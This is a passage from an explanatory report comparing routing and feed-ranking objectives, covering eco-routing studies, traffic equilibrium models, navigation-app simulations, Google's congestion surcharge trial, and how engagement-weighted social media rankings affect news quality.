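| Huang and Peng, time limit | Fastest route | 45% | 5.2% | +5 seconds |
| Zhu and colleagues, conventional car | Route driven | 31% | 4.5% | −14 seconds |
| Zhu and colleagues, hybrid | Route driven | 39% | 8.8% | +29 seconds |
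| Sahebdel and colleagues | Fastest route | Not reported | 4.2% | +3% |

The largest saving comes from the only planner in the table that could search every road without a time limit. The Californian and Texan studies were limited to routes that Google had already judged reasonable, which probably excluded many slow, economical ones.

All these savings are probably somewhat overestimated because each study used the same fuel estimates to pick the greenest route and to measure what it saved, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. The model that Zhu and colleagues used was off by 5.7% on a typical trip, so an apparent saving of 2% or 3% on a single trip may be entirely error.

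### What a litre costs in minutes

In the example of three routes, a driver who valued their time at €24 an hour would accept 4.5 extra minutes to save a litre of fuel, and one who valued it at €12 an hour would accept 9. The recorded trips show how many extra minutes it takes to save a litre in practice.

In Ann Arbor, the time-limited planner added about 2.3 minutes of travel for each litre of petrol it saved, assuming a litre weighs 0.75 kg. Both drivers would gain from that trade. Removing the limit saved more fuel, but each additional litre saved added about 11 minutes, which is too much for either driver. These are averages, and some of the routes that the limit ruled out would still have been worth taking.

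On the Californian trips, about half of the greener routes for a conventional car were also quicker than the route the driver had taken, by almost four minutes on average. These quicker routes account for two thirds of the fuel saved. Where the greener route was quicker, a planner that minimised time would also have improved on the driver's choice.

The other greener routes took 2.2 minutes longer on average and saved less than a tenth of a litre each, which works out to about 26 extra minutes per litre saved. With petrol at €1.80 a litre, that is worthwhile only for someone who values an hour of their time at no more than about €4. For hybrids, saving a litre took about 37 extra minutes, because they use so little fuel that there is less to save. Their greener routes were also slower more often, in nearly two thirds of cases.

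The quicker routes may be partly an artefact of the comparison. Zhu and colleagues compared each trip's recorded duration with Google's estimate for typical traffic at that hour on that day of the week. A driver delayed by an accident or by a detour to drop off a child would therefore seem to have missed a quicker route.

A ride-hailing company can also change the objective it uses to assign cars. Sahebdel and colleagues took 142 of the Austin trips and reassigned the cars to minimise emissions from driving without a passenger. Those emissions fell by 49%, and the average wait fell from 330 seconds to 302. But the longest wait rose from 32 minutes to 94 because the objective did not include waiting time. The method also relied on knowing every later request in advance, which no company does.

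The practical version sends a more distant car only if it saves enough emissions per extra unit of distance. Depending on this threshold, low-emission cars received between 7.6% and 16.6% of rides. Giving more weight to emissions therefore moves work away from drivers with less fuel-efficient cars, who tend to have lower incomes.

### Three properties of a good feed signal

A feed has many more possible objectives than a route planner, because a company can give any weight to each of a dozen or more actions. To narrow the choice, Milli and colleagues judge each action by three properties.

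The value-faithfulness of an action, such as a like or a click, is how much more likely a user is to take it on an item they value more than on one they value less. Value here means what the user would think of the item on reflection. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a good article and a 4% chance of liking a poor one, a like has a value-faithfulness of 0.06. If the chances of a click are 30% and 28%, a click has a value-faithfulness of only 0.02.

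Noisiness is the variance of the errors in predicting the action. It depends partly on how much data there is. Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on how they rated it, because there was far more viewing data.

Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for a producer to get more of an action without improving the item. Clicks are low in strategy-robustness because a producer can easily get more of them with a misleading title. YouTube moved away from views and towards signals such as likes and dislikes partly to discourage such titles.

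For users, the best weight on each action is proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

Suppose predictions of a like are typically off by 0.03 and predictions of a click by 0.02. Squaring these gives variances of 0.0009 and 0.0004, so the ratios are about 67 for a like and 50 for a click. The like is three times as faithful but gets only a third more weight because its predictions are noisier.

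This formula doesn't include strategy-robustness, even when producers try to game the ranking, because the two producers' equal efforts cancel out. According to the paper, this would not hold if the effort also improved the items.

Strategy-robustness matters a great deal to producers because the effort they spend gaming the feed is wasted. They do better when the feed relies on user actions that are hard to fake. They also do better when it relies on actions that faithfully reflect what users value, because this widens the gap between the two items and makes it harder for the weaker one to catch up.

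Producers compete hardest when predictions are moderately noisy. If predictions are very noisy, the ranking is nearly random and manipulation isn't worth the effort. If they are very precise, the better item is almost certain to win, so manipulation is again pointless. The weights that are best for readers can therefore lead producers to spend a lot of effort competing with each other.

### Ranking recorded posts again

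Milli and colleagues tested their formula on a dataset of about 70 million web links that people had shared on Facebook. For each link, the dataset records how often people viewed it and reacted to it, broken down by age, sex and political leaning. They used links from 2017 that had at least 100,000 views in a month, a small part of the dataset that accounts for about 90% of views. They ranked these links by six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sad and angry.

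They compared three sets of weights. The first was Facebook's at the time, which according to leaked documents gave a like one point and every other reaction five. The second made each weight equal to the reaction's value-faithfulness and ignored noise. The third followed their formula. For the last two, they estimated the weights from one month of data and used them to rank the next month's links.

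The weights from the formula gave users the most value. They also put less misinformation at the top than either of the other sets of weights, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers. The links they put at the top came from better-rated websites. These differences appear in plots, but the text doesn't give their size.

The result for user value is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had to define value themselves. They counted a love reaction as one unit and weighted every other reaction by its correlation with loves. By that measure, a flood report that made readers sad is worth little, even if they were glad to have seen it. The results for misinformation and website quality are more informative because the weights didn't depend on either.

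Accounting for noise also changed which reactions got the most weight, from loves and likes under faithfulness alone to loves and wows under the full formula. A likely reason is that people click "like" far more often, so errors in predicting likes are larger in absolute terms.

The test produced one ranking for everybody. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) studied what happens when each user gets their own ranking, using the politics community on Reddit, a discussion site where members post and comment on news articles.

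Reddit ranked these posts by votes and age, without predicting what a particular user would do. A post's score was the base-10 logarithm of its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), minus its age in seconds divided by 45,000. To keep the same score, a post needed ten times as many net votes every 12.5 hours. Moehring asked what would change if Reddit ranked posts by predicted comments instead.

The number of comments on a post depends partly on where it appears, so raw counts would favour posts Reddit had already put at the top. To measure the effect of position, Moehring compared neighbouring posts with almost equal scores, where a few votes decided which came first. Moving from second place to first raised a post's comments by about 44%. The effect was much smaller further down the page.

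With this correction, Moehring estimated how likely each of about 8,300 frequent commenters was to comment on each article, given its publisher's political leaning and credibility. A publisher counted as highly credible if its combined rating from six organisations was above a set threshold. Moehring then reordered the top 25 posts in about 2,100 archived copies of the page.

| How the 25 posts are ranked | Articles commented on, compared with Reddit's ranking | Average share from high-credibility publishers |
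|---|---|---|
| At random | −11% | 79.0% |
| Votes and age (Reddit's ranking) | – | 79.0% |
| Predicted comments, same order for everyone | +21% | 79.9% |
| Predicted comments, personalised | +23% | 79.0% |
| Predicted comments on high-credibility publishers only | +17% | 90.0% |

Ranking by engagement barely changed the average quality of the news people commented on. Even a random order gave 79%, so this figure mostly reflects which articles had already reached the top 25.

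However, results for individual users differed widely from the average. Under the personalised ranking, 41.3% of users ended up with a smaller share of credible news, and for some of them the share fell by more than ten percentage points. These were mainly people who already commented on less credible publishers, and the new ranking showed them more posts from such publishers. For most other users, the share rose slightly. The political range of what people commented on also narrowed for 71.4% of users. When every user got the same order, hardly anyone's share of credible news changed much.

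Moehring tested a simpler recommender on more than 180,000 users and found the same split in the publishers it promoted. A later version of the paper, *Personalization, Engagement, and Content Quality on Social Media* (2024), also reports that personalised engagement ranking widens the gap between users.

### The price of adding credibility

Moehring also tried objectives between the two extremes. The ranking scores each post by its predicted chance of a comment, multiplied by 1 − λ if the publisher is not highly credible. The company chooses λ, a number from 0 to 1. When λ is 0, the feed maximises comments on all posts, and when λ is 1, it counts only comments on posts from highly credible publishers.

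Suppose a user has a 1% chance of commenting on a post from a less credible site and a 0.8% chance of commenting on one from a credible newspaper. The newspaper's post ranks first once λ exceeds 0.2. The company loses few comments by changing the order, because the two chances are close.

The recorded posts contain many close calls like this. Setting λ = 1 reduced engagement by 5.0% compared with the personalised ranking that maximised comments. A smaller λ raised the average share of credible news by 6.8 percentage points and reduced engagement by only 2.0%. Moehring points out that a small difference between what a company wants and what society wants can therefore also lead to a large difference in the quality of news, even when total engagement hardly changes.

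Turning off personalisation reduced engagement by about the same amount and improved the average share of credible news by less than one point. This matters for laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets users of large platforms opt out of personalised recommendations. In this community, opting out would protect the users whose news gets worse under personalisation, but it would improve overall quality much less than changing the objective would.

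The community may not be typical, because its rules require every post to link to a news article and use the article's own headline, which leaves less room for clickbait. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, studied seven other platforms, including X, Bluesky and LinkedIn. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news*, they found that users on all seven engaged more with news from lower-quality sources than with news from higher-quality sources shared by the same person. Ranking by engagement on those platforms could lower the average quality of news as well as widen the differences between users.

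### What would change under the new objective

The studies of Facebook and Reddit use records that the old rankings helped produce. Moehring corrects for a post's position on the page but can reorder only the 25 posts that Reddit's formula put there. The study therefore can't test a newest-first feed, which would show many posts that never reached that page.

Facebook's records have a related problem because its feed tended to show a link to people it predicted would react. The share of viewers who chose the "love" reaction may therefore be a poor guide to how others would have reacted, and a feed with new weights would show the link to some of those others.

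Road data have similar gaps. In Ann Arbor, about 15% of the stretches of road had no recorded trips. Huang and Peng assumed that cars on those stretches drive at the speed limit, reasoning that little-used roads have little traffic. If cars drive more slowly on some of them, perhaps because of parked cars or poor surfaces, the planner will rate them too highly.

Moehring's calculation also assumes that users' preferences and the supply of articles are fixed. A reader whose feed fills up with unreliable news therefore keeps commenting on it at the same rate. Right-leaning and less credible publishers gained a larger share of comments under the personalised engagement ranking, which would give publishers a reason to produce more such articles, but the calculation leaves this out. The test on Facebook links also leaves out any response by producers. Milli and colleagues say this response is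 hard to measure even with an experiment, because producers compete for places in the same feeds, so a change that helps one group affects the others.

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* describes a field experiment on Twitter in which researchers made some users' posts appear more often than usual. The effect of the extra engagement on later behaviour varied widely between users. A researcher therefore can't correct for producers' responses to a re-ranked feed by assuming that they all respond in the same way.

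For routes, the main response would come from traffic. Huang and Peng assume that too few drivers use the new planner to affect anyone's speed. That is reasonable for a few hundred cars, but their time-limited routes add only five seconds to a nine-minute trip, and very little extra traffic would change that figure. Evening congestion already made the fastest routes about 13% slower than they would have been at the speed limit. If most drivers in the city followed the new advice, the recorded speeds would no longer apply.

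## Models of city traffic under different routing objectives

To work out what happens when most drivers follow the same advice, researchers use models in which the travel time on each road depends on how many drivers choose it. The modeller chooses whether to minimise time or fuel, as a planner for a single trip does. The modeller also has to choose whether each driver minimises that quantity for their own trip or somebody minimises the total for the whole city.

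### A bridge and a ring road

The economist Arthur Pigou described the basic problem a century ago with two roads between the same two places. In a modern version, 1,000 drivers cross a city every morning by either a ring road or a bridge. The ring road always takes 60 minutes. The bridge takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 6 minutes if 100 drivers choose it and 60 minutes if all 1,000 do.

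If each driver minimises their own travel time, they all take the bridge, because it is never slower than the ring road. Every trip then takes 60 minutes. This is a user equilibrium, a traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by changing route while everyone else keeps theirs.

If 500 drivers take each road, the bridge takes 30 minutes and the ring road still takes 60, for an average of 45. With a share x on the bridge, the average is

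60x² + 60(1 − x)

which is lowest when x is one half. The even split is therefore the system optimum, the pattern with the lowest total cost summed over all drivers.

Nobody is worse off under the even split than in the user equilibrium, but the split doesn't last if drivers choose their own routes. Anyone on the ring road can save almost half an hour by switching to the bridge. Switching adds 3.6 seconds to the trip of each of the 500 drivers already there, a total delay of 30 minutes that the driver who switched doesn't experience.

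The city can prevent this by charging drivers on the bridge for the delay they cause others. When a share x of drivers uses the bridge, each driver's trip takes 60x minutes, and the delay each causes the others also totals 60x minutes. With the charge, drivers compare 120x minutes with the 60 minutes of the ring road, so they stop switching when x reaches one half. The charge is then worth 30 minutes, or €12 to a driver who values an hour at €24. Since a trip over the bridge now takes 30 minutes plus a toll worth another 30, drivers are better off only if the city uses the money in a way that benefits them.

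### Counting the delay to others in five cities

Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, estimated how much time real cities could save in this way. They used mobile phone records to estimate who drives where in the morning rush hour, and assigned the trips to the road networks of Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto. Each driver in the model picks the route with the lowest value of

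own travel time + λ × delay caused to others

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the result is the user equilibrium, and at 1 it is the system optimum.

In the bridge example, even a small weight of λ = 0.1 moves 9% of drivers to the ring road and cuts the average travel time from 60 minutes to 55, a third of the possible saving. At 0.5, the average is 46.7 minutes, which is 89% of the possible saving. The first driver to leave the crowded bridge loses almost no time and saves the others a total of an hour, but a driver who leaves when traffic is close to evenly split loses 30 minutes and saves the others a total of 30.

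Çolak and colleagues found the same pattern in all five cities, and the more congested cities gained the most from a small weight. The table gives average trip times in minutes.

| City | Empty roads | Each driver minimises own time | Total time minimised | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 2.6 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 2.6 |
| Boston | 19.3 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 1.3 |
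| Lisbon | 22.4 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 2.1 |
| Porto | 15.3 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 1.1 |

The time saved is about 5% to 8% of the average trip, much less than in Pigou's example. A commuter in Rio loses 14.1 minutes to congestion, and perfect routing would recover only 2.6 of them. The rest of the delay comes from having so many cars on the roads at once. Çolak and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a well-chosen 1% of trips cut travel times by 18%, far more than any change of routes could.

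The effect on individual drivers also varies widely around the average. More drivers gain than lose, and tens of thousands of vehicles save about ten minutes, but others have to take slower routes. From Union Square in San Francisco to the airport, for example, the driver's fastest route takes 20 minutes, and the route that is best for drivers overall takes 25. Most drivers wouldn't notice a change of a minute or two, which is less than the normal variation from weather and traffic lights.

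Sometimes drivers can be rerouted without making anyone's trip longer. In a small network that Çolak and colleagues use as an illustration, 100 drivers can take a short link between two roads that slow down as they fill. Half of them use the link, and every trip takes 3.75 minutes. If nobody used it, every trip would take 3.5 minutes.

### Weighing carbon against time in six American cities

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth*, used records of where people live and work to model rush hour in San Francisco, Dallas, Pittsburgh, Miami, Denver and Philadelphia. They modelled each city twice, once with every driver minimising their own travel time and once with every driver minimising a weighted sum of their own time and carbon emissions.

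Travel times in the model rise with traffic according to a standard formula. In San Francisco, driving along a road filled to its rated capacity takes 1.5 times as long as when it is empty, and with twice that much traffic it takes about 2.7 times as long. Carbon emissions are proportional to fuel use, at 2,350 grams of CO2 per litre.

The main results use weights of 1 for time and 9 for carbon. Because Shi and colleagues measure time in minutes and carbon by litres of fuel, each driver minimises

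minutes + 9 × litres

This is the objective from the three-route example with k set to 9. Even with this weight on carbon, time makes up about two thirds of the score for an average Dallas commute, which takes 35 minutes and uses roughly 2 litres of fuel by the study's formula. Shi and colleagues value a minute at $0.30, which makes a litre of fuel worth $2.70. They treat the part above the pump price as a carbon tax.

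With the estimated population for 2025, the two objectives give these results:

| City | CO2, minimising time (tonnes) | CO2, weights 1:9 (tonnes) | Change in CO2 | Average trip, minimising time (minutes) | Average trip, weights 1:9 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 352 | 323 | −8.4% | 23.3 | 26.5 |
| Dallas | 880 | 853 | −3.0% | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 96.7 | 93.5 | −3.2% | 18.2 | 19.0 |
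| Miami | 51.6 | 50.1 | −2.8% | 9.65 | 10.2 |
| Denver | 241 | 235 | −2.5% | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| Philadelphia | 971 | 937 | −3.4% | 36.1 | 36.6 |

Emissions fall and trips take longer in every city. In Dallas and Philadelphia, travel time rises by only 1.6% while emissions fall by about 3%, whereas in San Francisco travel time rises by 13.6% and emissions fall by 8.4%.

In San Francisco, the fuel saved looks too small to justify the extra time, even by the objective's own standard. No car in the model uses more than 0.26 litres per kilometre, and an average trip there is about 6.5 km long, so the average saving is at most 0.14 litres. Trips take 3.2 minutes longer on average, which is more than 20 minutes per litre saved, although the objective values a litre at only 9 minutes. The reason is the same as on Pigou's bridge. Each driver accepts a slower route only if it saves enough of their own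 fuel, but a driver who moves to a busy street also slows down everyone already on it. When San Francisco's drivers each minimise minutes + 9 × litres for themselves, the city's average for that sum is higher than when they all minimise time. In Dallas, trips take roughly 10 extra minutes per litre saved, which is close to break-even.

### Why the routes get shorter and slower

Cars in this model use the least fuel at 73 km/h, about 4.3 litres per 100 km. They use 15.6 litres per 100 km at 20 km/h and 17.8 at 15 km/h. Slowing from 20 to 15 km/h therefore raises fuel use per kilometre by 14%, so a route that is a fifth shorter saves fuel even if traffic on it moves at 15 km/h instead of 20.

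Suppose a driver can choose between a 10 km route that takes 30 minutes and an 8 km route through the centre that takes 31. By the study's formula, the longer route uses 1.56 litres of fuel and the shorter one 1.41. A planner that minimises time picks the longer route. If time and fuel are weighted 1:9, the planner picks the shorter route because its score is lower, at 43.7 against 44.0. When thousands of drivers take the shorter route, the streets in the centre fill up and trips there take longer than 31 minutes.

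The average trip shortens in this way from 13.6 to 13.2 km in Philadelphia and from 17.5 to 17.2 km in Dallas. In Dallas, distance falls by 1.8% but emissions fall by 3.0%, so shorter trips can't account for the whole saving. Some drivers there may also have left expressways, where cars in light traffic travel at 90 km/h, well above the most economical speed.

The fuel formula probably makes short, congested routes look better than they are. It levels off at 26 litres per 100 km for a car that is barely moving, but a real engine burns fuel while it idles, so its fuel use per kilometre has no upper limit as traffic slows to a stop. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the emission models used in practice are more complex, and that their method may underestimate congestion when the population grows a lot.

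Congestion on the short routes gets worse as a city grows. In the forecast with the fastest growth, using the 1:9 weights in San Francisco in 2050 cuts emissions by 12.4% compared with minimising time, but lengthens the average trip from 35.4 to 46.4 minutes. Shi and colleagues suggest widening the short links that fill up most, which make up 0.46% of the city's road segments. Doubling their capacity would cut emissions under eco-routing by about 3% and travel time by about 28%, before counting any extra trips that the faster roads attract.

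A much smaller weight on carbon can occasionally reduce both emissions and average travel time. Both fell in Pittsburgh under the forecast of rapid growth when a litre of fuel was counted as only 15 seconds of driving. This can happen because a user equilibrium for time doesn't minimize the city's average travel time, so a small shift away from it can save time as well as fuel.

### Navigation services in Florence, Milan and Rome

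In the six-city model, either all drivers follow the new objective or none do. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) varied the share of drivers who follow navigation advice, and used routes that commercial services recommend. They estimated morning trips in Florence, Milan and Rome from the GPS records of private cars, then requested a route for each trip from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom's fastest, shortest and eco-routing settings. Eco-routing balances travel time against fuel use.

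The researchers fed the routes into SUMO, an open-source simulator that models each car individually and includes queues at traffic lights. They varied the share of cars following one service's advice from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and simulated each share ten times with a different random selection of cars. The other drivers looked for the fastest route but misjudged it, because the simulation multiplied the expected time on each stretch of road by a random number between 1 and 5.

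Cornacchia and colleagues measure route diversity by counting the stretches of road that at least one car uses. Diversity rises very slightly while few drivers follow the navigation services' advice, then falls as more do. When everyone follows it, diversity is 12% to 14% lower in Florence than when nobody does, 4% to 7% lower in Milan and 10% to 14% lower in Rome. The services send traffic to motorways and other major roads, which make up about 6% of the network. In Milan, these roads' share of emissions rises from 10% to 26%.

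In heavy traffic, CO2 emissions per car fall at first in all three cities as more drivers follow the advice, but the later trend depends on the city and the service. In Florence, emissions are lowest when 70% to 80% of drivers follow the advice, and the benefit shrinks after that. In Milan, emissions with Google Maps and the TomTom services keep falling until full adoption, for a total drop of 19% to 22%, while emissions with Mapbox and Bing Maps are lowest at 60% and 70% adoption, respectively.

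Rome has the least favourable results. Emissions there are lowest when 20% of drivers use Bing Maps, or when 40% use Google Maps, Mapbox or TomTom's fastest routes. At higher adoption, emissions with each of these four services rise above the level without navigation, by up to 9.1% for Bing Maps and 2.2% for Google Maps. Cornacchia and colleagues think the results differ between the cities because Rome's major roads were already busy before any drivers followed the advice, while Milan's had spare capacity.

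TomTom's eco-routing follows similar trends to the other services, so an environmental objective for each trip doesn't prevent the problem. Eco-routing does seem to have delayed the problem in Rome, where it works best at 70% adoption, the highest figure for any service there, and isn't among the four services that end up worse than no navigation. Sky TG24 reported the study's publication in *Nature Communications* under the title *Navigatori satellitari fanno male all'ambiente* (2026), meaning "satnavs harm the environment". That is too broad, because every service cut emissions in heavy traffic when few enough drivers used it.

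Emissions can fall even as drivers use fewer routes. Cornacchia and colleagues also ran the experiment on an artificial grid of streets. When all the cars travelled between the same two points, route diversity and emissions both kept falling as more drivers took the fastest route. Emissions levelled off only after the researchers added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first, because cars then got in each other's way at junctions.

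The simulation leaves out live traffic information. Cornacchia and colleagues requested all routes in advance, based on typical traffic, so the services keep sending cars to a main road after it has jammed. A real app would divert some of those cars, which suggests that the results at full adoption are too pessimistic. Cornacchia and colleagues, however, think the real effects are probably larger, because apps and drivers continually adapt to each other.

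*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) uses a model of two routes to show how live recommendations can make traffic worse. If most drivers have an app and nearly always obey it, traffic settles close to the user equilibrium, which can be slower on average than the pattern without the app. The app may also direct more cars to one route than can enter it, so a queue builds up at the start even though the two routes together have enough room for everyone.

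### Google's result for Salt Lake City

*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) also used SUMO but reached a more favourable conclusion. The researchers, all at Google, simulated a day in Salt Lake City in December 2020. They started from routes that people had really driven, then assigned randomly chosen cars to the fastest route in the traffic at that moment. They chose as many cars as there were requests to Google Maps for directions. Travel time for those cars fell by 6.5% and CO2 emissions by 1.7%. Roughly half of the cars were already on the fastest route, and for the rest the reductions were 12.5% and 3.4%.

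The only objective in this simulation was travel time. Emissions fell because the faster routes were mostly shorter too, much like the Californian trips where the greener route was also faster.

The result differs from the Italian ones partly because Arora and colleagues count only the cars that follow the advice, so the 1.7% excludes any slowdown those cars cause for other drivers. The streets were also fairly empty because of the pandemic. Arora and colleagues expect larger savings in heavier traffic, but in Rome heavier traffic brought larger savings only while few drivers followed the advice.

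A navigation service can also save more if drivers choose badly without it. Cornacchia and colleagues assume large errors of judgement, which may be why their savings in Milan reach 22%. The example of the bridge and the ring road shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose some of the 1,000 drivers get an app that recommends the fastest route, which is always the bridge. The table gives the average time for all drivers, in minutes, under two assumptions about the drivers without the app.

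| Drivers with the app | Others all take the ring road | Others split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 45 |
| 25% | 48.8 | 45.9 |
| 50% | 45 | 48.8 |
| 75% | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 |

If drivers without the app stick to the ring road out of habit, the app helps until half of all drivers have it, and then the benefit shrinks to nothing as more drivers get it. If drivers without the app split evenly between the routes, the app raises the city's average trip time from the start. Counting only the app's users would hide this increase. When a quarter of drivers have the app and the others split evenly, its users' average trip drops from 45 minutes to 37.5, but the average for the whole city rises.

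The Salt Lake City and Italian results are therefore compatible. Other studies of eco-routing have also had mixed results. According to Shi and colleagues, *Network-wide impacts of eco-routing strategies* (Ahn and Rakha, 2013) found that eco-routing usually cut fuel use, and cut it further as more drivers took part. *How does Eco-routing affect total system emissions?* (Antúnez and Levin, 2023) found that wider use raised emissions in some cities and lowered them in others.

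### What to minimise, and for whom

A routing objective specifies what the system minimises and whether it does so for the individual driver or for everyone. Invented figures for the two roads can illustrate how each choice affects fuel use. A car uses 4 litres on the ring road. On the bridge, it uses 1 litre plus 4 litres times the share of drivers who take the bridge, because cars burn more fuel in heavy traffic.

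| Minimised | Counted for | Drivers on the bridge | Average time (minutes) | Average fuel (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Each driver alone | 100% | 60 | 5.00 |
| Time | All drivers together | 50% | 45 | 3.50 |
| Fuel | Each driver alone | 75% | 48.8 | 4.00 |
| Fuel | All drivers together | 37.5% | 45.9 | 3.44 |

In this example, each driver saves a litre of fuel on average if all drivers switch from minimising their own time to minimising their own fuel. They save a litre and a half each if the planner instead minimises everyone's total travel time, even though it ignores fuel. With other figures, eco-routing for each driver separately could save more. On empty roads, it makes no difference whose time or fuel use the planner counts, because no driver delays another.

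Çolak and colleagues varied whose travel time the routing took into account. Shi and colleagues changed the quantity each driver minimises, and TomTom's eco-routing also optimises each trip separately. None of these studies simulated routing that minimises a city's total emissions, so it is still unknown how much more that would cut emissions than ordinary eco-routing.

The two choices call for different policies. Shi and colleagues propose a carbon tax on fuel as a practical way to introduce eco-routing across a city. A tax per litre makes drivers pay for the fuel they burn themselves, but not for the fuel others burn in the queue behind them. A city would need a charge that rises with congestion, like the toll on Pigou's bridge, to make drivers pay for that fuel too.

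A navigation app could, without charging anybody, recommend routes that account for the delay to other drivers, but its users could ignore those recommendations. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that today's services optimise each trip separately because they can't make drivers comply. In the simulations, every driver who gets a route follows it. Google could not assume this in its experiment on real roads in ten cities.

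## Field trials and everyday use of routing objectives

Google tested a new routing objective on real roads in ten American cities, including Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago, Seattle, Atlanta and Salt Lake City. *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions* reported the results in *Nature Cities* in June 2026. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes how Google ran the experiment.

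### A surcharge on busy roads

In each city, the researchers picked about 100 stretches of road that regularly jam or carry very heavy traffic at rush hour. They changed Google Maps to add a penalty for these stretches, on top of their travel time, when it compared routes.

Suppose a route over one of these stretches takes 25 minutes and another takes 26. A planner that minimises time picks the first. If the planner adds a two-minute penalty to the busy stretch, the first route counts as 27 minutes and the planner picks the second. A driver whose only alternative takes 35 minutes gets the same route as before. Google also favoured alternatives with similar travel times and similar types of road. As a result, fewer than 2% of the trips it observed got a different recommendation.

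The surcharge works like the toll on Pigou's bridge, except that only the planner takes it into account and nobody pays it. It pushes traffic slightly towards the system optimum, without anyone having to calculate that optimum.

Moving a few drivers can help the rest. If 20 of the 1,000 drivers on Pigou's crowded bridge switch to the ring road, the bridge takes 58.8 minutes instead of 60 for the 980 who stay. The 20 who switch still take 60 minutes, as they did before.

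### Why Google assigned days and not trips

Companies usually compare random groups of users in an A/B test. On shared roads, this can give the wrong answer because rerouting some drivers can shorten the trips of those who keep their old route. In the bridge example, the 20 rerouted drivers take 60 minutes and the others take 58.8, so the comparison would suggest that rerouting adds 1.2 minutes to a trip. In fact, it saves the other drivers almost 20 hours in total and makes nobody's trip longer.

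For six months, Google alternated between the new routing and the ordinary routing across a whole city on consecutive days. This setup, called a switchback design, compares the same roads under both kinds of routing, so it includes the effect on drivers who kept their route and on drivers who don't use the app.

Frequent switching also guards against changes unrelated to routing. If Google had used the old routing for three months and the new routing for the next three, a school holiday or a wet autumn could have looked like an effect of the new routing. Since a week has an odd number of days, strict daily alternation gives each Monday the opposite treatment from the Monday before.

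*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) tested the switchback design on internet traffic, where users also compete for limited capacity. The study ran experiments on two comparable network links at the same time to estimate the full effect of a change, then used five days of those data to imitate other designs. A switchback gave an accurate estimate and no false positives. A before-and-after comparison around a single changeover produced false positives on most measures.

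A switchback still misses slow changes. If a driver discovers a good back route on Tuesday and uses it again on Wednesday, the two days look more alike than they should, so the estimate is too small. If people gradually start driving more because the roads have improved, they do so on both kinds of day, and the comparison can't detect the increase.

### Who gained and where the traffic went

Arora and Kreidieh report these changes on treatment days, averaged across the ten cities:

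| Roads | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted stretches | Speed | About +2% |
| Targeted stretches | Fuel used per distance | −0.5% to −1.0% |
| All affected stretches | Speed | About +0.35% |
| All affected stretches, at peak times | Speed | About +0.5% |

The affected stretches include the targeted ones and every other road that gained or lost traffic because of the change. They matter more for judging whether the change helped overall, because speeding up 100 bottlenecks would achieve little if it only moved the jams elsewhere. Average speeds across all the affected stretches still rose, although these estimates are less certain.

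The researchers got these figures from a statistical model that estimates the effects for all cities and hours together. When there is little data for a city at a given hour, the model uses results from other cities and hours. This makes the estimates more stable, but it can also make the cities look more alike than they are.

The gains are hard for an individual driver to notice. Where traffic moves at 30 km/h, a 2% increase in speed saves about 2.4 seconds per kilometre. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes the news site SFGate, gives the cut in travel times as 0.7%, or about eight seconds on a 20-minute trip. The gain was larger in cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways and speeds rose by about 4.6%.

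Everyone who drove on the targeted stretches could benefit, whether or not they used Google Maps. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the city's central highway to many roads around the edge, each of which took a small share. According to Arora and Kreidieh, these outer roads kept up higher average speeds even with more cars.

The effect on the rerouted drivers is less clear. Google chose alternatives that it predicted would take about as long, but Arora and Kreidieh don't report those drivers' times separately. The fuel figures are also per distance driven, so longer routes would offset some of the saving. If 2% of trips became 5% longer, total distance would rise by 0.1%. That would cancel between a tenth and a fifth of a fuel saving of 0.5% to 1.0%, even if the saving applied to every road in the city.

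Published estimates of the climate benefit differ. Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons of greenhouse gases per city per year, while SFGate reports about 1,000 tonnes a year, the emissions of about 200 vehicles. Either amount is small for cities with millions of cars, and both are modelled estimates, since nobody measured exhaust emissions directly.

A stronger surcharge might do more, but probably not in proportion to its size, because the first drivers to leave a jam help the most, as in Çolak and colleagues' models of five cities. Large improvements might also attract more traffic, an effect called induced demand. Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author of the study, told SFGate that this is why "we only operated at the margin".

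Google hasn't said whether it told the cities or the drivers about the experiment, and declined to answer when SFGate asked. On treatment days, drivers who thought the app was showing them the best route for their own trip sometimes got one chosen partly to benefit others.

### How often drivers choose and follow an eco-route

In the ten cities, Google changed the recommendation, and most drivers had no reason to notice. An app that shows each route's fuel use lets drivers decide whether saving fuel is worth the extra time. In *Modeling Drivers’ Route Choices and Route Compliance*, Yu, Bao and colleagues tested such an app in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where Huang and Peng had calculated how much fuel eco-routing could save.

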